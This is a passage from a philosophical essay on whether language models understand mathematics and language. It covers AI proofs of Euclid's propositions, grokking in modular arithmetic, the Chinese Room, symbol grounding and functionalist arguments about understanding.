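The zeros are uncertain because the judge presumed a proof was valid unless it found one of a few listed defects, and human experts reviewed only some of the proofs by Opus 4.6. Still, all three models proved hundreds of propositions, often citing definitions, with few or no detected errors.

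They also worked differently from Euclid. About 40% of Opus 4.6's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's, and telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference. For example, Proposition 18 of Book V states, in modern notation, that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. Euclid argues by contradiction, using three earlier theorems. The AI proof instead uses his definition of equal ratios, under which a : b = c : d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb (as greater, equal or less) in the same way that mc compares with nd.

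A direct proof of this kind has to compare m(a + b) with nb. If n is no greater than m, m(a + b) is greater, and the same is true of c and d. If n is greater than m, subtracting mb from both sides reduces this to comparing ma with (n − m)b. By assumption, that comparison has the same result for c and d, which proves the proposition.

This proof applies the definition, which the models in the Potemkin study often failed to do. It also shows why the proposition is true. But the *Elements* is one of the most widely discussed books in mathematics, and later editors of Euclid also gave direct proofs, so the model may have learned one in training. Li and colleagues kept the original proofs out of the prompt, but they couldn't remove them from the training data.

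### The same answers from a different concept

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that even a perfect record of correct answers would not be enough to show that a model understands mathematics. They adapt a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which "x quus y" equals x + y if the sum is no larger than some enormous number n, and 5 otherwise. If every sum anyone has checked is below n, we can't tell from the answers whether a model has learned addition or quus. The exception could depend on anything, and in one of their examples 2 + 2 equals 5 only on line 1,389 of a proof.

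They conclude that a proof from a reliable model gives only very probable knowledge, like a fast test for prime numbers that has a tiny chance of error. They don't count this as mathematical justification, however small the chance of error.

One could reply that people also learn addition from a finite number of examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that mathematicians share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way, whereas language models are already known to respond strangely. But this answer weakens their claim that the argument doesn't depend on models staying unreliable. If strange errors are a reason to suspect that models have deviant concepts, that suspicion should weaken as the errors become rarer. Models and people would still differ in origin, which justifies testing models more thoroughly but doesn't show that the models' concepts are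 deviant.

Researchers can also look inside a model. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition fails for long numbers, it would be computing something like quus, and researchers could discover this by tracing the computation before anyone came across a wrong sum.

Lean offers another safeguard, since its kernel applies an explicit definition of addition and would reject a step that relied on quus. Tanswell and Berg object that a model may also have translated the theorem into Lean, and might have turned it into a different or trivial statement. This risk is real, but a person can check the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. About 58% of the main October results have no Lean proof, so someone has to check the whole argument for each. Tanswell and Berg expect checking to become harder as models improve, because people are bad at staying alert for rare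 mistakes, especially in confident and fluent writing.

### Which errors would tell the difference?

If correct answers are compatible with both understanding and imitation, the pattern of errors may be more informative. Tanswell and Berg recall that early models reliably proved that √2 is irrational, but often failed with √3, √8 or √23. The proof for √3 is less famous than the one for √2, but hardly more difficult. With √8, copying the proof for √2 leads to a false step. If a² = 8b², then 8 divides a², but it doesn't follow that 8 divides a (8 divides 16, but not 4). Errors that depend on a problem's familiarity rather than its difficulty suggest imitation.

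The errors of Claude Opus 4.6 in the *Elements* look different. Its three runs contained 26 faulty proofs, but it didn't fail on any proposition all three times. A deviant concept should cause trouble nearly every time a proof needs it, so these errors look more like slips. They weren't completely random, since four propositions went wrong in two runs and chance alone would produce about 0.5 such repeats on average. Heath's proofs of the propositions with errors average 755 words, compared with 314 for all the propositions, so the model did worse on long arguments, where a person would also be more likely to slip.

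The theorem about primes could provide a sharper test. The trick of multiplying the listed primes by the divisor and subtracting 1 works only if every prime that doesn't divide the divisor leaves a remainder of either 1 or one less than the divisor. Divisors 3, 4 and 6 meet this condition, but 5 and 8 don't.

A model that imitates published proofs would tend to get the textbook cases right but also use the trick where it doesn't work. A model that understands the proof should be able to decide for any divisor whether the trick works, and name the step that fails, even in unfamiliar notation. It should make more errors as calculations get longer, not as problems become less like published examples, and it should be able to correct them when someone points out the faulty line. Researchers could start sorting recent systems' errors this way, because First Proof has released the second-round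 proofs with the referees' reasons. But 24 errors in 16 proofs are too few to separate the effect of length from that of familiarity.

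## When does a working model of a subject count as understanding it?

We treat understanding as an ability to do things with a subject when we ask which divisors the prime trick works for and which step fails for the others. Many philosophers see it this way, though they disagree about which abilities matter and whether abilities are enough. They also distinguish understanding from the feeling that often comes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Henk de Regt's argument that an "aha" moment is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. It also cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or what bicycle pedals do, when they are badly wrong. So we can ask whether a machine understands a proof without first deciding whether it is conscious. For the same reason, a machine's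 claim to understand is weak evidence that it does.

### Explaining a fact and seeing what it depends on

Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why a fact is true has "cognitive control" over the connection between the fact and the reason for it. They can follow another person's explanation, give one themselves, and draw the right conclusions in similar cases. Accepting the reason isn't enough, as in her example of a person who believes on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but has only a dim idea of how one claim supports the other. A student could likewise memorise that the proof about primes needs a minus sign "because of the remainders".

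We can test for this kind of control by changing the proof to multiply the listed primes by 2 instead of 4. The listed primes are all odd, so twice their product leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. Adding 1 gives the remainder of 3 that the proof needs, while subtracting 1 gives remainder 1, so the minus sign must become a plus. For the list 3 and 7, the plus gives 43, a new prime with remainder 3, while the minus gives 41, which has remainder 1. Someone with control over the proof can work out that the sign must change, but someone who only remembers the published version will write a minus again.

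In *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, Stephen Grimm holds that to understand why things are one way and not another is to grasp what the difference depends on. He later compared this to having a map of variables joined by arrows and being able to anticipate how changing one variable would change the others. In the proof, the right sign depends on the multiplier, and whether either sign works depends on how remainders multiply. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014), he adds that we grasp the actual relationships, not sentences about them.

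This suggests a test inside a language model, similar to the edits of Othello boards. If the model represents the multiplier and uses it to choose the sign, replacing its representation of 4 with its representation of 2 should shift probability from the minus sign to the plus sign.

Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding is a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information, and that how someone came to grasp them matters much less. He imagines a reader with dyslexia whose misreadings happen to turn every falsehood in a bad history of the Comanche into a truth, and says this reader could come to understand the subject by luck. Duncan Pritchard and others object that understanding has to come from a reliable source. Next-token training could satisfy both sides, because a network that formed an accurate model of arithmetic by predicting millions of mostly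 correct calculations would not have formed it by luck.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people who understand something must be able to put their reasons into words. Linda Zagzebski thinks they usually can, while Grimm thinks understanding can be inarticulate. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the one when adding 36 and 59. This correctly explains why the sum is 95 but misdescribes the model's own calculation. On Hills's account, understanding requires only an explanation of the sum. Someone who ties understanding to insight into one's own reasoning would count the false description against Claude.

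Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa doubt that understanding requires special abilities, because even ordinary knowledge requires abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, one must be able to notice when it changes. If they are right, asking whether a machine understands a subject is closer to asking whether it knows the correct explanation.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

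A mathematician can verify every line of a proof and still not feel that they understand it. Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Avigad gives two proofs of the theorem that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7².

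One way to prove that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares is to expand (a² + b²)(c² + d²), add and subtract 2abcd, and regroup the result as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this, but the choice of 2abcd seems arbitrary. The other proof uses complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1, each of which has norm a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so multiplying two sums of two squares must give another. This also explains the formula in the first proof, because (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i.

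In *Understanding in mathematics* (2024), Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris propose that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. In the proof about primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, the plan is to build a number N that must have such a prime as a factor but isn't divisible by any prime on the list. N is certain to have such a factor if it leaves remainder 3 itself, and no listed prime can divide it if it differs by 1 from a multiple of them all. Four times the product of the listed primes, minus 1, meets both conditions.

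Adding 3 would also give the right remainder, but then the prime 3 can divide N. With the list 3 and 7, N would be 87 = 3 × 29, where 3 is already on the list and 29 leaves remainder 1. Someone who sees the plan can repair this version by leaving 3 out of the product, which gives 4 × 7 + 3 = 31, a new prime with remainder 3.

Lean's kernel can confirm the original proof without representing any of this. If a language model could reject the version with 3, explain what went wrong and repair it, that would show it had more than a list of valid steps. Avigad also counts the ability to discover the proof and others like it as part of understanding.

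### A machine that looks up every answer

All these tests except the one inside the network rely on behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that behaviour can never be enough. He imagined a machine that can hold any conversation of up to an hour because its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into that time. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with it and types the next sentence. After the examiner's reply, it finds a conversation that starts with those three sentences, and so on.

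This machine would explain the minus sign, switch to a plus for the multiplier 2 and repair the version with 3. But it only searches a list, and Block concludes that it has no intelligence. Two systems could therefore behave identically, even in situations that never arise, though only one is intelligent. The cause of behaviour matters in more ordinary cases too. Block writes in a later text, read in MIT's course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, that the same movements are a throw with one mental cause and a dance to get ants off with another.

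Critics point out that nobody could build the table. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, a conversation of 500 tokens could go 10⁵⁰⁰ different ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that passed the test would have to produce its answers in some other way, so a long conversation on unexpected topics could still be good evidence of intelligence.

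This weakens the thought experiment as an argument against testing behaviour, but not as an argument about what intelligence is, because an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. The size of the table also doesn't rule out a system that relies on a large collection of shortcuts, like those in Othello-GPT.

Another objection is that the machine's answers are themselves at fault, because it only recites what its programmers composed. But this objection also depends on where the words came from, which is a fact outside the conversation. And it applies much less to language models, which often write sentences that nobody composed.

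Block's machine poses a problem for any account that equates understanding with abilities. Avigad wants a theory of mathematical understanding to describe abilities without saying how students, algorithms or neural networks carry them out. But he also thinks abilities build on one another, as adding long numbers builds on adding single digits. The entry for 36 + 59 in Block's table does not depend on the entry for 6 + 9, which is a reason not to credit the table with the ability to add.

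### Concepts, facts and principles

If understanding depends on the internal process, we need to know which processes count. Beckmann and Queloz address this question for language models. Like Kvanvig and Grimm, they see understanding as a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing, as Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge does. Beckmann and Queloz also require such a feature to affect the output. They add that training selects features for what they do, which gives each one a function, so activating for the wrong bridge is an error.

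*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts. In a simplified case, the network has a large parameter linking the bridge feature to a feature for being in San Francisco, so activating the first activates the second. These links stay fixed after training, but a network can also track a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with its board.

*Principled understanding* is having a compact procedure that generates many facts, instead of storing each fact separately. In the proof about primes, this would be a general method for multiplying remainders rather than a list of products. Recognising a prime under different descriptions would be conceptual understanding, and keeping track of what N stands for would be state-of-the-world understanding.

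### From a memorised table to a general method

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which is addition on a circle. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. The network's circle had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so the answer to 55 + 71 was 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the researchers kept some of them out of the training data.

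The network soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, so it had memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

By then, the network had learned to treat each number as an angle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, where k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles x and y with the school formulas

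cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives every possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is highest when c is correct. It needs no separate step for subtracting 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

With k = 1, neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart. The correct answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. Larger values of k separate neighbours better but give high scores to some numbers farther away, so the network adds up the scores for five values of k. The table shows this with three values chosen for illustration.

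| Candidate for 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 14 | k = 28 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.712 | 0.014 | 1.72 |
| 17 | 0.975 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.97 |
| 21 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 2.89 |

The number 21 is still too close for comfort, which is why further values of k help.

Nanda and colleagues disabled different parts of the network at various points in training to see when the method appeared. It formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as the network discarded those answers. It discarded them because of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that in effect penalises storing thousands of separate answers. The networks reliably generalised only when training included such a pressure towards simplicity. Memorising had already brought accuracy on the training sums to 100%,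 so prediction error alone doesn't explain the change.

The objection about the size of Block's table does not apply to this example. A table of 12,769 answers fits easily on any computer and would agree with the trained network on every possible sum, so only their internal processes distinguish them.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network's procedure meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, including the abilities Hills and Grimm describe. Their reason is that it unifies many facts and extends to new ones. This seems too generous. The network can't explain a sum or follow someone else's explanation. If the circle had 114 positions, the network's angles would all be slightly wrong, while a person who understands clock arithmetic could adapt at once. The network has a general method for one narrow task, which is an important part of understanding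 but leaves out most of what Hills asks for.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge part of this limit. They call what a network learns in training *crystallized* understanding, and the ability to find a new principle for a new kind of problem *fluid* understanding. They thought language models were weaker at fluid understanding, and pointed to ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Newer models have since scored far higher than earlier ones on the original ARC puzzles, so this evidence has dated quickly.

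### Shortcuts, unity and truth

In their 2023 review, *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer described a field almost evenly split over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Beckmann and Queloz quote their description of concepts as "the fundamental units of understanding in human cognition". Mitchell and Krakauer doubted that language models had concepts like ours, which include causal knowledge and let people learn from few examples. But they allowed that different kinds of systems might have different kinds of understanding, suited to different problems.

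The studies of features and circuits narrow this disagreement but don't end it. They show that language models contain something that functions partly as a concept does, but also that models use many methods at once, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway makes all sports more likely as the next word, and another links Jordan to basketball.

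Sometimes a model has a good method, but a poor one overrides it. Researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms can outweigh its effect when the content is absurd. Models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a sensible argument about fruit, although both are valid.

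Psychologists have long known that people also judge arguments by their conclusions, so this mistake can't by itself show that a model lacks understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because they can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another. They conclude that even broad success gives us less reason to trust a model than to trust a person, because we can't tell which members produced it.

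Kvanvig's account requires someone to combine pieces of information into a unified whole. But a system can have some unity without a central controller. Othello-GPT's many local rules, for example, all seem to work on a single internal representation of the board. A model that writes out its reasoning can also check one step against another. The relevant test is whether it corrects its wrong answer about apples when someone asks it to judge only the form of the argument, and then applies the lesson to a new example.

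Another criticism is that language models are indifferent to truth. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, traces the label "bullshit generators" to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech made without regard for whether it is true. Pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, so a good predictor will continue a flat-earth pamphlet with more false geography. But a student who doesn't care about the right answer may still understand the question, and an actor can play a fool without being one. Indifference to truth is a good reason not to rely on what a system says. It counts against understanding only if the system also can't tell the true account from the false one, or doesn't revise its conclusions when shown that they conflict with each other.

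### Degrees and subjects

Avigad points out that understanding a mathematical category comes in degrees, even though an object either belongs to the category or doesn't. A student who understands prime numbers can recognise them and explain why 1 isn't one, while a number theorist can do far more. We say both understand primes because the context determines which abilities we mean. Subjects also differ in size. It takes much less to understand that the tumble dryer isn't running because someone unplugged it than to understand the American Civil War.

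A model may understand one part of a situation and miss another. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, correctly said that this person would expect chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to predict that the person would know it held popcorn. By Grimm's standard, the model had missed how belief depends on what someone can see.

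Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the story stated that the contents of a transparent bag are visible. The models could often work out what a person believes, but failed to infer that the person could see the popcorn through the bag, so these errors don't show a failure to understand other minds.

Lin recommends asking which tasks a particular system performs reliably, instead of choosing between the claims that language models think like people and that they understand nothing. That is a better question, but a list of tasks may leave something out, as Block's argument and the modular addition experiment show. Beckmann and Queloz would also ask which mechanisms perform each task, since the same model may reproduce one proof from memory and work out the next.

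The claim that language models in general do or don't understand therefore has no clear meaning until someone names a system, a subject and a standard. The right standard depends partly on what the system is for. A program that fills in missing signs in published proofs may need only a reliable rule, but a tutor has to explain to a student why adding 3 seemed to work and then didn't.

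## What could be missing even if a model does everything understanding does?

Suppose a language model passes every test of understanding described so far. It can identify the divisors for which the prime trick works, repair a broken proof, and explain the repair to a student. Researchers who look inside it find a general method. Some philosophers would still deny that it understands. Some would say that symbols learned from text alone mean nothing to the system that processes them. Others would say that understanding is, or requires, conscious experience, and that the system has none.

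Understanding and consciousness could occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the possibility that running a program might create understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog but understand no human language.

### Answering in Chinese without knowing Chinese

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to some researchers' claim that programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood stories. The programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate it, such a program can answer no, although the story doesn't say so.

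John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass him stories and questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back, going only by the shapes of the characters. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any of the Chinese. A computer running those rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

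Searle's argument goes further than Ned Block's conversation machine, which shows only that good answers can come from a list. Searle's rule book can contain any program, so it could list every multiplication in Othello-GPT, including those that update its internal board. Someone could do this arithmetic by hand without knowing that it had anything to do with a game. If Searle is right, finding a world model inside a network doesn't show that the network understands anything.

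The most common objection is the systems reply, which Block was among the first to make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* puts the objection this way: the thought experiment encourages us "to focus on the wrong agent". According to the reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored data and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise all of this, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger.

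This answer assumes that nothing inside Searle could understand Chinese unless he did. David Cole points out that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers wouldn't be Searle's. Cole and Block both think that a man who had memorised the program would be more like two people in one head. Searle rejects a version of this idea, saying that the English-speaking part of him would know that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part would know only that one squiggle follows another. But this assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether the Chinese part knows more than that. Searle complains in turn that his critics simply insist that the system must understand. Both complaints are fair. The thought experiment shows that a man can run the program without understanding Chinese, but it doesn't show that running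 the program creates no understanding.

The room is also much harder to imagine than it seems. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one per second without a break, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to write a single token. To do it in his head, he would also have to memorise all 100 billion parameters. Anyone's intuition about what such a man would or wouldn't understand is hard to trust.

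Steven Pinker and others think the room's slowness misleads us. They compare us to someone who waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Tim Maudlin, who is critical of Searle's argument, replies that a very slow system could still think. This exchange gives us a reason to distrust the intuition that the room doesn't understand, but no reason to think it does.

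Searle also argues more generally that no program is enough for a mind, because programs are purely formal, minds have meaningful contents, and form alone is never enough for meaning. David Chalmers parodies this by arguing that following a recipe can't make a cake, because recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form alone is never enough for crumbliness. The parody works because following a recipe produces a physical thing with properties the recipe lacks. A running computer is also a physical thing, with causes and effects in the world, so the question is whether these can connect its symbols to what they stand for.

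### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols we don't know. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be extremely difficult, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on a language they already know and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks learning it as a first language this way would be impossible. He asks how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself, rather than only to the people who interpret them, as with the symbols in a book.

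His own answer is that some words must be tied to the senses. To ground "horse", a system needs a detector that identifies horses from the images they cast on its eyes or cameras, and doesn't confuse them with mules or donkeys. It can then learn other words from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra after reading that it looks like a striped horse.

Harnad wrote about older AI programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped that neural networks would supply the detectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that Searle aimed his criticism at neural networks too. They argue that language models face a new version of Harnad's problem, because a model that learns only from text turns words into vectors and back without any contact with the things the words refer to.

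In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024), Martin Schüle uses Gottlob Frege's 1892 distinction between sense and reference to describe what could be missing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but different senses, because they present it in different ways. Schüle argues that nothing in a purely text-based model refers directly to external reality. Such a model has no perception, so it can't know which chair someone means by "that chair".

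The problem is less serious for mathematics. As Schüle notes, it is hard to say what "the number 2" refers to even when a person uses it. Nobody has seen a prime number, and mathematicians learn most of what they know about primes from definitions and proofs. But children start by counting objects, so one could still argue that human arithmetic is connected to the world in a way that a model's arithmetic is not.

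Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, even in principle. They take meaning to be mainly the connection between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They illustrate the argument with two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts one person off and answers in that person's place.

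*To Dissect an Octopus* describes two of the tests that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller propose. In one, the remaining islander builds a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks what her friend thinks. In the other, she is being chased by an angry bear and asks for advice, with only some sticks to hand. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it doesn't know what coconuts, bears or sticks are.

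As a prediction about language models, this was wrong, since chat systems easily give sensible advice about both bears and catapults. The octopus has never seen a bear, but it has also read nothing except two islanders' conversation, whereas a language model has read what many people have written about surviving bear attacks. The models' success shows that text contains a great deal of practical knowledge, more than the octopus story suggests. But Bender and Koller rule out in advance that any amount of text could be enough for meaning, so no test of a model's advice could refute or support their claim.

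### Which side is left?

Even a perfect predictor couldn't work out from text which side is left. It could learn that the heart is slightly to the left, that most people write with their right hand, and that west is on the left of someone facing north. But people in a mirror image of our world would write the same books. A language model wouldn't see that their letters were reversed, because it receives only ID numbers. This is one of the cases in which different worlds produce the same text.

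Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill would say that a model that does everything understanding does is missing very little. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that meaning comes largely from a concept's role, which is how it connects to other concepts and which inferences it supports. Some expressions have a meaning but refer to nothing. One of Frege's examples is "the least rapidly convergent series", which mathematicians understand even though for every convergent series there is another that converges more slowly. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can find out what a model's words mean to it only by studying how its internal states relate to each other, and that knowing it learned from text isn't enough to tell us.

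The mirror world shows that role can't be everything. "Left" has the same role there as here, but it picks out the opposite side.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen explain the difference by the history of words, drawing on a philosophical tradition going back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Suppose you overhear a mathematician's name and know nothing else about her. If you ask what she proved, your question is about her, because your use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who knew her. The text a model learns from has a similar history, because people in our world wrote it and used "left" for this side rather than the other. The model's word "left" could therefore refer to left, although nothing in the text shows which side that is.

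But a printed book also contains words with this history, and nobody thinks the book understands them. The account works only if a model counts as a speaker who takes part in the practice of using the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle never accepted this way of explaining meaning and continued to regard meaning as subjective and tied to consciousness.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for grounding, the connection between a model's internal states and the world, in how training shapes those states. On the theories they use, a state represents something if it carries information about it and exists because carrying that information was useful. A bee's dance, for example, represents the location of flowers because dances that led other bees to flowers helped the hive survive. Next-token training rewards states for matching text, but human feedback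 can also reward them for matching the facts, because raters prefer true answers. Mollo and Millière therefore think models trained with human feedback are good candidates for grounding.

Schüle disagrees because he thinks such training mostly controls the output and leaves the internal representation much as it was. He points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities with meaning before their developers added this stage. Another weakness is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most raters share a false belief about bears, the model's states will match that belief rather than the facts, because the model is still connected to the world through people, as it is when it learns from ordinary text.

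### What can be recovered from text?

William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues studied part of this question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They considered assertions, such as a line of code checking that 2 + 3 equals 5. Their hypothetical learner can ask whether any two expressions are equal in a given context, but never sees an expression's value. They wanted to know whether this learner could represent two expressions the same way exactly when they mean the same thing.

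If every expression has the same value in all contexts, a learner can correctly represent which expressions are equal. It lists all possible expressions, shortest first, and represents each one by the first expression on the list that equals it. Both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 then become "5", although the learner has no information about what 5 is. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression it started with.

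This can fail when an expression's value depends on its context, as a variable's does. Two expressions then have the same meaning only if they have the same value in every context. Two functions might agree for every number up to a billion and differ at the next one, and no finite number of questions can rule out a later difference. Merrill and colleagues prove that, for some languages of this kind, no procedure can build the right representations.

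These results assume a learner that must be exactly right for every language in a class and can learn only by asking whether expressions are equal. The negative result is also less specific to text than it seems, because a learner that could see the values themselves, one context at a time, would still have to check infinitely many contexts. People get around this by using the rules of algebra, which they already know, to prove that x + x always equals 2x. The theorem doesn't rule out a model using rules that it has read.

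In 2022, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen obtained a more positive result about sentences. They assumed that writers avoid redundancy. After "Nobody came to the party", a writer has no reason to add "Ann didn't come to the party", because the first sentence already implies it. The probability that one sentence follows another therefore gives some information about which sentences imply which. They proved that if writers avoid redundancy in this way, all such implications can be worked out from a perfect next-token predictor.

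Merrill and other colleagues tested this on real language models in 2024. A similar test identified implications well above chance, though not perfectly, but it worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. The researchers suggest this is because people are often redundant on purpose, for example when they explain something. Text does contain information about what follows from what, but the assumption behind the method for extracting it was wrong.

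All these results concern relations between expressions, the part of meaning that Piantadosi and Hill emphasise. Those relations don't determine which side the word "left" refers to.

### Images, tools and actions

One captioned photograph of a left hand would help, provided the camera didn't reverse the image. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of today's most powerful models also process images, audio or video, which they convert into tokens. The claim that symbols learned from text alone have no meaning therefore doesn't directly apply to these models.

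Images can also fill ordinary gaps in knowledge. Keller and Eisenmann report a suggestion that models failed the transparent popcorn bag test because they had never seen one. But text can often fill such gaps too, as it did when the story stated that the bag's contents were visible.

Searle had already considered a robot with a camera and legs, controlled by a computer. He imagines himself in the computer's place, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs. He doesn't know this and just follows the rules, so Searle thinks the camera only adds more meaningless symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of connection between a camera and a symbol, not that every connection would be wrong.

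Acting can also expose a system's mistakes. Lin describes products in which software treats a model's output as an action, such as a database query or a move in some environment, and adds the result to the model's next input. If a model writes a program and the program crashes, the crash doesn't depend on what any rater believes. When developers train a model on such results, they reward internal states for matching how the software behaves. By Mollo and Millière's standard, such training is better evidence of grounding than a large collection of captioned pictures, which a model might use only to predict more captions. They argue that a system's states can refer to things without images or a body, and that having either doesn't guarantee that they do.

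### Does understanding feel like anything?

When a reader of the proof about primes sees why the sign must be a minus, the reader's experience changes, but philosophers disagree about what the change is. Some think there is a distinct experience of understanding. Others think there are only familiar experiences that accompany understanding, such as mental pictures, words in the reader's head and relief.

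Galen Strawson compares two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom speaks the language. The same sounds reach their ears, but their experiences are very different, and Strawson thinks the difference is understanding. Sceptics such as Jesse Prinz and Peter Carruthers reply that the French speaker also hears where each word ends, forms images of what the newsreader describes and reacts to the news. These differences might be enough to explain the contrast. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can remove a person's grasp of a sentence and leave the rest of their experience unchanged.

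Even if there is an experience of understanding, it might not be necessary for understanding. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you correctly answer 12, but your experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If you did understand the question, your understanding didn't consist in that experience. A number theorist also understands primes while she is asleep and dreaming about something else. Someone who ties understanding to consciousness can reply that she would have the right experience if she woke up and thought about primes. Understanding would then require the capacity for the experience rather than the experience itself, and a machine might still lack that capacity.

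Terry Horgan holds that thoughts can't really be about anything without conscious states that feel a certain way. Harnad has come to a similar view. He thinks sensors and movement can solve the grounding problem by connecting a robot's symbols to the world, but that this would still leave out feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it and what it leads to, whatever it is made of. If understanding is a state of this kind, a system that does everything understanding does has it, and nothing can be missing. Some functionalists say the same about conscious experience.

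Functionalists support their view with a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace a neuron in Otto's brain with a tiny device that sends exactly the same signals, and then replace another, until none of his own neurons are left. His behaviour never changes, and he still says that he sees why the proof needs a minus sign. If his experience faded, he could never report it, because a report would require some signal in his brain to be different. Functionalists find it hard to believe that someone could lose all experience without being able to notice.

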